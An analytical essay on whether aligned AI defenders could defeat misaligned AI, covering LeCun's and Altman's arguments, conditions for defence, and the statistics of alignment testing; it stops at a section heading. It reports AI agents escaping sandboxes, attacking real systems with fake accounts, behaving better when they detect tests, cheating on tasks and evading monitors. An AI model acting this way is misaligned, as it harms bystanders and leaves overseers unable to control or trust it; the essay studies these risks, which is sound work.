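# Whether aligned AI systems could defeat misaligned ones, and what alignment must achieve for that to work

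## What the proposal says and who has made it

One proposal for dealing with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is to use aligned AI against it. Companies, governments and ordinary people would run aligned systems that detect, block or shut down misaligned ones. The idea has circulated since at least 2015. Its best-known short form comes from a January 2024 interview with TIME, in which Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, described the coming contest as "my good AI against your bad AI".

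LeCun used the phrase in answer to two worries. Meta was releasing its language models for anyone to download, and the interviewer, Billy Perrigo, asked what would happen if attack turned out to be stronger than defence. LeCun replied that society could keep the technology secret and hope, or, as he preferred, open it up so widely that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". Perrigo then asked about someone programming their own urge to dominate into an AI. LeCun widened the claim to cover AI that behaves badly "either by bad design or deliberately", and said that smarter, good AIs would take it down, much as police and armies deal with people.

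Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere even though the police keep a legal monopoly on force. Asked whether that was going well, he called guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI, and said what matters is whether there is some way for AI to go right. He conceded part of the comparison with this reply. A legal monopoly works for the police because they also have more people and better equipment than almost any armed citizen. If anyone can download an AI as strong as the one the police run, the comparison holds only if the good AIs outnumber the bad ones or are better than them.

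LeCun gave his reasons at more length on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expects AI to become capable gradually, perhaps reaching the level of a cat first, rather than someone switching on a superintelligence at a single moment. He expects developers to learn to build guardrails along the way. Many groups work at once, and breakthroughs spread quickly. He says others reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months. He therefore expects some groups to succeed in making controllable systems, and if another group's system goes rogue, it will be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". For example, a hostile government's propaganda AI would first have to get past a voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would file the message as spam.

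LeCun told Fridman that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, "are not controllable". He was counting on good AIs of a different design, which would choose their outputs by optimising a stated objective, with guardrails such as obedience to humans written into it. In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compared writing those guardrails to writing laws for people, and the whole task to the decades of engineering that made airliners safe. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Trial and error suits aviation because people can ground the fleet and fix the fault after a crash. Whether it suits AI depends on whether the early failures are small enough that people can still fix them.

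Sam Altman had made a similar argument eight years earlier. In December 2015, when he and Elon Musk were launching OpenAI as a non-profit that would give its work away, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" (quoted in Alexander 2015, *Should AI Be Open?*). He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it.

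Altman's inference from mostly good people to mostly good AIs assumes that each AI does what its owner wants. Musk came close to stating this premise in the same interview. Elektor Magazine quotes him hoping for AI as an "extension of yourself" instead of a large central intelligence. If AIs don't do what their owners want, most people could be decent without most AIs being decent.

Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, attacked that premise the same month. He pointed out that debating who will use a superhuman AI presupposes that somebody can use it. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and therefore finishes first. Open publication gives Dr. Good's results to Dr. Amoral. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to adjust, since many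 roughly equal AIs would then exist. But he thought a sudden jump more likely, such as a system going from a cow's intelligence to solving P = NP, a famous open problem in mathematics, within a month. Progress since 2015 has been more gradual than that, and several companies now have comparable models, which favours Altman's picture but does not settle whether those models will do what their owners want.

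LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, and he remains as confident as before. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents of AI agents escaping control. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he dismissed AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow development, arguing that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once. He still wants there to be many AIs, controlled by many different parties. In a United Nations speech that Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and promoted Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model that each country could adapt. His view of language models is less clear. In Seoul he said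 that developers can tune them not to give dangerous answers, but the description of a recent podcast interview, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, lists among its topics why he believes they are intrinsically unsafe. In the UN speech he granted that they are smart in mathematics and in coding, a skill that is also required for breaking into computers.

Altman and OpenAI have moved further from their original position. Altman still objects to concentrated power. He said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that OpenAI does not want to be the only company, and Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that he ranks concentration of power beside loss of control over alignment. But he no longer thinks that having many AIs is enough protection. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman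 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

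OpenAI still promotes a narrower form of the older idea. Its policy blueprint from October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urges governments to get advanced AI to people who defend computer networks. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a period in which AI may give those defenders an advantage, though perhaps only briefly.

### Aligned, misaligned, rogue, corrigible

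LeCun and OpenAI disagree, partly over terminology, about the most serious incident so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked, inside badly designed sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run tests). OpenAI classes the episode as misaligned activity because nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and they got around the controls meant to isolate them.

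An aligned AI reliably tries to do what its legitimate overseers intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. The agents were not aligned by that standard on this occasion, because the people who built the sandbox clearly intended them to stay inside it. LeCun may still be right that a better sandbox would have held them, but an AI that behaves well only when it is contained is a poor candidate for policing other AIs.

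The definition concerns what an AI tries to do, so an aligned AI can still fail through lack of skill. Its overseers must be "legitimate", which excludes a thief who has stolen a copy. Some people use "aligned" more broadly, for an AI that shares human values. An AI with its own values, even good ones, might disobey its overseers whenever it judged that humanity would be better off, whereas an AI that does what its overseers intend will serve them even if their purposes are bad. The narrower sense is more useful for judging defenders, but it leaves the conduct of the people in charge as a separate problem.

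A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and overseers did not intend. It need not be hostile or ambitious. LeCun argues that a desire to dominate has to be hard-wired, as evolution hard-wired it into humans and baboons but not into orangutans, and that nobody would build or buy an AI with such a desire. This is a fair reply to the view that intelligence brings ambition with it. It is a weaker reply to Alexander, who worried about aims that nobody chose. He cites the old complaint that computers do what programmers tell them, not what programmers meant.

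A misaligned AI becomes a rogue AI once it acts outside anyone's control, for instance by running copies of itself on machines its developer cannot reach. A corrigible AI lets its overseers correct it, retrain it and shut it down. Alexander explains why people cannot take this for granted. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google patches the program, but a more powerful AI might act to stop the patch, much as people would fight visiting aliens who claimed to have made humanity with a defect and offered to correct it.

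Takeover means that AI systems gain power over the world that humans cannot take back. It could happen without violence or a single dominant machine. It could also come from a defending AI as well as a rogue one, because an AI strong enough to beat every rival might be strong enough to keep the power it won.

### Misaligned AI and misused AI

Both Altman's Dr. Evil and LeCun's "bad guys" are people. An obedient AI working for a criminal is a different problem from an AI with aims of its own, although the damage may look the same. The police can arrest or deter the criminal, who usually wants to go on living in the world afterwards, and the obedient AI stops when the criminal does.

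The difference between misuse and misalignment matters even more for the defenders. When a criminal misuses an AI, the defenders' own AIs still obey their owners, just as the criminal's does. When an AI attacks because its training went wrong, the defenders' AIs may have been trained similarly, perhaps by the same company, and may have the same fault. Much of the available evidence comes from cybercrime and other misuse. It is good evidence about whether attack or defence has the advantage, but little evidence about whether the defenders' AIs would stay loyal in a conflict with misaligned ones.

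Some cases involve both misuse and a rogue AI. For example, a person might deliberately give an AI the goal of gaining power and then lose control of it.

### What it would mean to defeat a misaligned AI

People who say that good AIs will defeat bad ones may mean any of four outcomes. The most ambitious is prevention, in which defending AIs find dangerous flaws during training or close off the means of attack, so that no misaligned AI gets the chance to do serious harm. Under containment, such an AI exists but is kept away from money, computers, weapons and gullible people. LeCun's spam filter is an example, since the propaganda AI keeps running but doesn't reach anyone. Removal means finding every working copy and shutting it down, which is what "taking them down" suggests. Finally, aligned AIs might outcompete the others, holding so much more of the world's computing power and wealth that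 rogue systems survive only as a nuisance, as organised crime does in a well-run country.

Some of these outcomes are harder to reach than others. Removal fails if even one copy stays hidden, while a society that outcompetes its rogue AIs can tolerate many hidden copies. A police force can likewise be successful while thousands of crimes go unsolved, because society recovers from each crime. But society cannot, by definition, recover from a takeover, so a defence that stops nearly every attempt may still fail to prevent one.

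### Six conditions

Whichever outcome its supporters have in mind, the strategy needs six things to be true.

1. A trustworthy and capable defending AI exists, and people know that it is trustworthy. LeCun expects some developers to succeed in building controllable systems. That helps only if others can tell which developers those are.
2. There are enough such AIs, with enough computing power behind them. Altman's "many, many AIs" gives no ratio. The usual argument that a majority would suffice rests on what the researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans with resources similar to an unaligned AI's can gain influence about as well as it can.
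3. Defence is feasible at a price that defenders can pay. This was the point of Perrigo's first question to LeCun, and some kinds of attack may cost far less than stopping them.
4. Defenders can find rogue systems and lawfully stop them, although the law limits what a private defender may do on other people's computers.
5. Defending AIs will in fact act against other AIs, and will not ignore them, warn them or cooperate with them.
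6. They act in time, and the protection lasts. Alexander's Dr. Amoral finishes before Dr. Good has a defender ready, and OpenAI's window may close.

A failure in any one of these conditions can be enough to defeat the defence. A large force of loyal and able defenders achieves nothing if it cannot find its target, or if the attack is over before it starts work. If, for illustration, each of the six conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all six would hold with probability 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. They are not independent, so the figure could lie anywhere from 40 percent, if no two failures ever coincided, to 90 percent, if the conditions always held or failed together. A real advance in alignment would improve the first, second and fifth at once, and a hidden flaw in a widely used training method would damage the same three. Some conditions can make up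 for weakness in others, as when a large enough majority of defenders can sustain a defence that requires more resources than the attack. Other conditions conflict, because every month that a developer spends testing whether a defender deserves trust is a month in which someone less careful may release something worse.

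## What a defending AI must be like before it can be trusted

LeCun expects some developers to build controllable AI. In everyday use, "controllable" means that the owner can switch a system off and that it mostly follows instructions. That kind of control is much harder to maintain when the system is fighting other AIs than when it is doing office work. The opponent may be as capable as the defender and will try to deceive it, and the owners have to give the defender power over real systems. They will also run many copies of it and use it to help build its replacement. If control fails in any of these situations, the defender becomes a second threat.

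### What the job demands

A defending AI must remain aligned when it is as capable as the AI it opposes. A developer who can align only last year's models has no trustworthy defender against newer threats. Evidence from weaker models applies to stronger ones only partly, at best. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky calls this the lab mice problem: researchers cannot learn how a skilled deceiver behaves by studying AIs that are too weak to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limit of its analysis, that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

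The defender must also stay loyal while others try to subvert it. One common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the AI will read. An office assistant occasionally sees such material, whereas a defender reads logs, code and messages from hostile systems all day. In December 2025 the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way round the rules of every system they tested. Several hours of work is a real obstacle to a casual attacker, but not much of one to a rogue AI that can work without rest.

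Usefulness can conflict with this kind of robustness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, it had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work among the models compared and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. A defending AI has to agree to a lot of work that looks like hacking, which makes it harder to spot the requests it should refuse.

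A defending AI must also keep behaving well once it has real authority. Karnofsky compares the difficulty of testing for this to King Lear's problem. Lear had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they had his kingdom from how they treated him while he still held it. Testers face the same problem because the only tests they can safely run are ones in which they can still shut the AI down. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, gives a reason to expect trouble at this point. Developers give an AI a goal and an approximate set of rules, written in ordinary language. If the AI can't reach the goal without stretching the rules, it has reason to search for loopholes, as a clever legal team does. Defence often creates this kind of conflict. For example, the quickest way to stop a rogue AI running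 on a hospital's servers may be to crash the servers.

Authority also complicates corrigibility, because an attacker who can impersonate the overseers could order the defender to stand down. The defender has to obey a shutdown order from its real overseers and ignore the same order from anyone else, while fighting an attacker who may have compromised its communications.

Finally, alignment has to hold across copies and successors. Bengio points out that one trained AI can run as hundreds of thousands of instances at once. This makes a good defender easy to multiply, but it also puts any flaw from its training in every copy. A police force can investigate one corrupt officer in a thousand, but if every officer is a copy of the corrupt one, no honest officers are left to investigate. Other developers' defenders may share the flaw too if they were trained with similar methods. The copies will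 also help design later models, as AIs already do at the leading laboratories, and each generation has to pass on its overseers' intentions accurately. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of producing a faithful successor, the chance of ten faithful successors in a row would be only about 60 percent.

### Does the defender need the attacker's abilities?

In *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, Chris van Merwijk proposes that an AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AIs it defends against if it is to prevent a takeover indefinitely without crippling humanity. It may need them to a higher or lower degree, and it may need extra ones, such as skill at tracking suspects. He argues that this mostly rules out relying on a weak defender. The demands described above would matter less for such a defender, because it would be easier to understand and could not take over the world if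 it went wrong.

He offers analogies and mechanisms rather than a proof, and says his thesis may be too strong as stated. One analogy compares hackers with computer security staff. Both have to understand operating systems and how they break, so a reformed hacker can work in security, and a security expert who turned malicious could write malware. Attackers look for one hole while defenders look for all of them, but both draw on the same knowledge. Very lopsided conflicts also contain evenly matched ones. An occupying army and a guerrilla band fight different wars, but when a few soldiers from each side meet in a street, both sides need to shoot straight.

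If van Merwijk is right, the defending AI has everything it would need to take over except the goal of doing so. People's confidence that it lacks that goal would then have to be as strong as their fear of the misaligned AI.

Van Merwijk himself describes the main exception to the thesis. An attacker has to show that a vulnerability exists and a defender has to ensure that none does, but the defender can rule out whole categories of vulnerabilities instead of going through them one by one. In formal verification, programmers prove mathematically that software cannot fail in certain ways, which takes quite different skills from hacking. A cruder measure, such as disconnecting a water plant's controls from the internet, also stops remote intruders, even those whose skill the plant's engineer could never match.

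AI is making some of these measures easier. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Such a model is not weak, but people would not have to trust it to use its proofs, because a small, simple program can check each step and catch any false step from a misaligned model. However, the checker does not establish that the theorem is the right one to prove. For example, a proof that a program never leaks a password does not protect against an AI that persuades an employee to reveal it.

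Karnofsky hopes for a middle option, in which AIs are limited by design. They might, for instance, know a lot about software and nothing about human psychology, or care only about the next few hours. Such AIs might patch the security holes that dangerous systems would otherwise exploit. Developers could also split the necessary skills among many narrow AIs, none of which could take over alone. But he expects unlimited AIs to eventually be more powerful than limited ones, and warns that a team of limited AIs can be more dangerous than any of its members.

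The symmetry thesis therefore seems strongest for removal, where the defender has to anticipate an adversary that changes its plans and needs access to the places where it hides. The thesis is weaker for prevention and containment, where people can do much of the work in advance with methods that hold against any attacker. It also concerns the defender's capabilities, which are separate from its access. A defender that knows how to break into a power station but has no connection to one is safer than one with a connection. But withholding access also slows the defender down, and van Merwijk's word "indefinitely" matters here because weak defenders with strong security around them may hold out for some years but not permanently.

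### How much a passed test proves

Karnofsky illustrates the difficulty of choosing a defender with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging only by interviews and work trials the child designs. Some applicants are honest, some want only to please, and some are after the money and so have good reason to interview well.

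How much confidence a passed test justifies depends heavily on how often misaligned models pass it. Suppose 1,000 models, half of them aligned, take a test that aligned models pass 95 percent of the time and misaligned ones 60 percent of the time. Then 475 aligned models and 300 misaligned ones pass, so someone who knows only that a model passed should be 61 percent confident that it is aligned, up from 50 percent before the test. If misaligned models pass only 5 percent of the time, 25 of them pass, and the same result justifies 95 percent confidence.

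In general, if p is the probability of alignment before the test, a the pass rate of aligned models and m the pass rate of misaligned ones, then the probability after a pass is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·m).

Making the test easier for aligned models to pass hardly helps. If every aligned model passed the weaker test, confidence that a passing model is aligned would rise only from 61 to 62.5 percent. That confidence depends almost entirely on m, the share of misaligned models that pass, and on how confident people were before the test.

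| Confidence before the test | After a pass, if 60% of misaligned models pass | After a pass, if 5% of misaligned models pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 68% |
| 50% | 61% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

Repeating a test adds confidence only if misaligned models that pass once might fail later. If each run of the weaker test gave them a fresh 40 percent chance of failing, seven passes in a row would raise confidence from 50 to 96 percent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, and if the same 60 percent of misaligned models pass every time, the later tests don't expose any of them. Anthropic's case for its own models also depends on combining separate pieces of evidence. Its *Risk Report* concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that it rates as each making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat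 unlikely". The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and an alignment assessment. Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they would fail for separate reasons, but a model that was good at hiding its aims could weaken more than one of them at once.

Retraining can make a test less informative. A developer who retrains every failing model until it passes may be removing the misalignment or teaching the model to conceal it. In the second case m rises towards 95 percent, and once it gets there a pass carries no information. Karnofsky raises the same worry about tools that read a model's internal workings, since developers who penalise whatever looks unsafe might select for models whose workings only look safe.

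On a test like the weaker one, a failure is more informative than a pass. Only 25 of the 225 models that fail it are aligned, so one failure lowers confidence that a model is aligned from 50 to 11 percent. This is a reason to give a single serious incident more weight than a long run of good results.

How confident people must be that an AI is aligned depends on how much power they plan to give it. Being 95 percent confident is plenty for a spam filter, but for an AI with the abilities that van Merwijk thinks a defender must have, it leaves a one-in-twenty chance of giving those abilities to a misaligned system.

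### How current models measure up

Anthropic's sandbox tests produced an encouraging result in 2026. The company recorded how often models placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent, close to Opus 5.5's 3.3 percent. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model also got better at finding software vulnerabilities, so the drop was not due to weaker capabilities.

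A rate of 3.1 percent is still high for a defender. Over 100 independent temptations of the same kind, a model with that rate would have about a 96 percent chance of giving in at least once. The rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower, because testers design their scenarios to be tempting, but a rogue AI could do the same.

The earlier model, Mythos 5, had already had such a lapse with effects outside a simulation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project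 and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A defender with this habit would be dangerous even without any wish for power, since it could convince itself that the bystanders weren't real.

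Mythos 5.2 did much better, but the reason is disputed. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

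Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow a model to suspect a test but ask it to behave the same whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring whether such suspicion has an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card's finding that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36 percent. As cheema complains, Anthropic does not report whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

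A small outside experiment suggests an answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Anyone who had seen only the labelled version would have put Fable 5.2's cheating rate at about a fifth of its unlabelled level. That is the number m from the calculation above, and it is moving in the wrong direction. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

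If tests before deployment are unreliable, people can monitor the defender while it works, but this is also getting harder. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

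Models' written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to their thinking. AISI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to keep getting harder (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

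Reading a model's internal activity might get round both problems, because a model would find it harder to disguise its workings than its behaviour. Anthropic already uses such readings in its audits, and the 43 percent figure comes from them. But they work only while people can interpret that activity, and AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study based partly on 25 expert interviews, warns that they may lose this ability as developers build new kinds of system. AISI also found that newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the likely decline of current ones.

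There is still a good case for optimism. Within one family of models, a troubling behaviour fell by more than 90% while capability rose, as one would hope if alignment were an engineering problem of the kind LeCun describes. The known incidents look more like recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task than a bid for power, and they seem to be rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on one Claude model's willingness to report another. AISI warns about the future, but it judged in its interview study that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's models. In *Fable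 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in the newest model remains low.

Anthropic itself has become slightly less confident, however. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, the rating in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 was "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

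METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the reasoning behind that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. That offers some reassurance about using these models for ordinary work, but much less about using one as a defender, because a defender strong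 enough to stop a dangerous AI would no longer have those limits.

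## If no developer can produce an aligned AI

METR's reassurance about today's models rests mainly on what those models cannot yet do, and their abilities may keep growing while nobody learns to align them reliably. LeCun and Altman expect good AIs to prevail because many groups will be building AI, but that helps only if some of those groups can produce an aligned AI. If none can, adding more developers won't provide any defenders. Running more copies of a misaligned AI won't either, since every copy has the same aims as the original.

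*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who can't get one AI to do good work are unlikely to do better by adding more. Misaligned AIs with different aims might hold one another in check for a while, but none of them would be doing it for people's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades, compare people who use misaligned AIs to police one another with a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children can reward sociopaths who inform on the others, but only until the sociopaths can seize the treasure that pays for the rewards.

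### Failure that looks like success

If no developer can produce an aligned AI, the situation is more dangerous when the models look aligned. Governments and companies would then use misaligned systems as defenders and give them the access to networks and shutdown controls that defenders need, leaving themselves worse off than if they had no defenders. If every new model instead lied clumsily and sabotaged its work, developers would know that they had no defenders, and nobody would put such a model in charge of a power grid's security.

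A model that hid its aims could bring this about, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes how it could happen without deception. The paper examines the plan to have AIs do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. That research has to produce an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. People can easily check some of the work, such as whether a program runs, but they are much worse at judging what an honesty test in a simulated office implies about a model with real power. Training the AIs on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

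Correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption and people count them as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. In most sciences later experience exposes such errors, but in alignment that experience may be the release of a misaligned AI.

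### Five developers

The chance of getting aligned AIs depends heavily on whether developers fail together, as a small example shows. Five developers each have a 20 percent chance of producing an aligned AI, so on average one succeeds. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, and the probability that at least three do is 6 percent. If all five use one method that works for everybody or for nobody, both probabilities are 20 percent. In a third case, which mixes the first two, there is a 50 percent chance that no developer can succeed, and otherwise each has an independent 40 percent chance.

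| | Separate chances | One shared method | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of aligned AIs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one aligned AI | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| A majority aligned | 6% | 20% | 16% |
| Some aligned and some misaligned | 67% | 0% | 46% |

Using aligned AIs against misaligned ones makes sense only when some developers succeed and others fail, which are the situations counted in the last row. If all developers share one method, there is a one in five chance that every AI is aligned, and otherwise none is, so the strategy is either unneeded or unavailable. Even when both kinds of AI exist, the aligned ones are usually outnumbered. They are a minority in 61 of the 67 percentage points with separate chances, and in 30 of the 46 in the mixed version.

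Adding developers helps less than one might hope. If twenty developers have independent chances of success, the chance of at least one aligned AI rises to 99 percent, but the chance of an aligned majority drops below 0.1 percent. If they all share one method, both chances stay at 20 percent. In the mixed version, the chance of at least one aligned AI cannot exceed 50 percent, however many developers there are.

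In the mixed version, people can also learn from one another's results. If four of the five developers have visibly failed, the fifth's chance of success drops from 20 percent to under 5, because alignment is then probably out of reach for everyone, and that would be a good reason to stop. But if the four misaligned models appear aligned, people will conclude that alignment is achievable and trust the fifth more.

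### How alike the developers are

Developers have good economic reasons to resemble one another. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of somebody else's. Those that train their own have reason to use methods that have already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Some developers also use distillation, in which they train a model on another model's outputs, and the new model may pick up the other's faults. When a company uses its current model to help build the next one, the new model can also inherit flaws.

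There are also few methods for aligning models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) sorts those in practical use into two classes. The first is to reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on the training having covered similar situations. The second is to steer a model towards the well-behaved part of the text it learned from. Under heavy training on very hard tasks, such a model may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to reach the goal. If most developers rely on these two approaches, a problem that neither can solve would affect nearly all of them.

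*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if both are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or base architecture.

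*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who independently answered "about 50 percent" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

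All three studies measure mistakes of knowledge and judgement. Models could make the same mistakes about history and still differ in loyalty. The investigation of Mythos 5's attacks on real systems is more relevant, because the investigators found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Other evidence suggests that a developer's effort matters a lot. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, lists the faults of earlier models in *Alignment is not solved*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler. The faults varied from model to model, and developers have since reduced many of them. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's automated audits. Leike also warns that making an equally capable evil version of Claude would be "pretty easy". Even a perfect alignment method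 would leave some misaligned AIs, because some people would skip it or deliberately undo it.

The mixed version therefore looks the most realistic of the three. The same obstacle can stop every developer, and if a solution is found, it helps only those who use it. The 50 and 40 percent figures are invented, and the right numbers depend on how capable the AIs are. With today's models, careful developers clearly get better results than careless ones. Researchers disagree about whether any developer could align a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost every mental task.

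### The case that nobody can align a superintelligence

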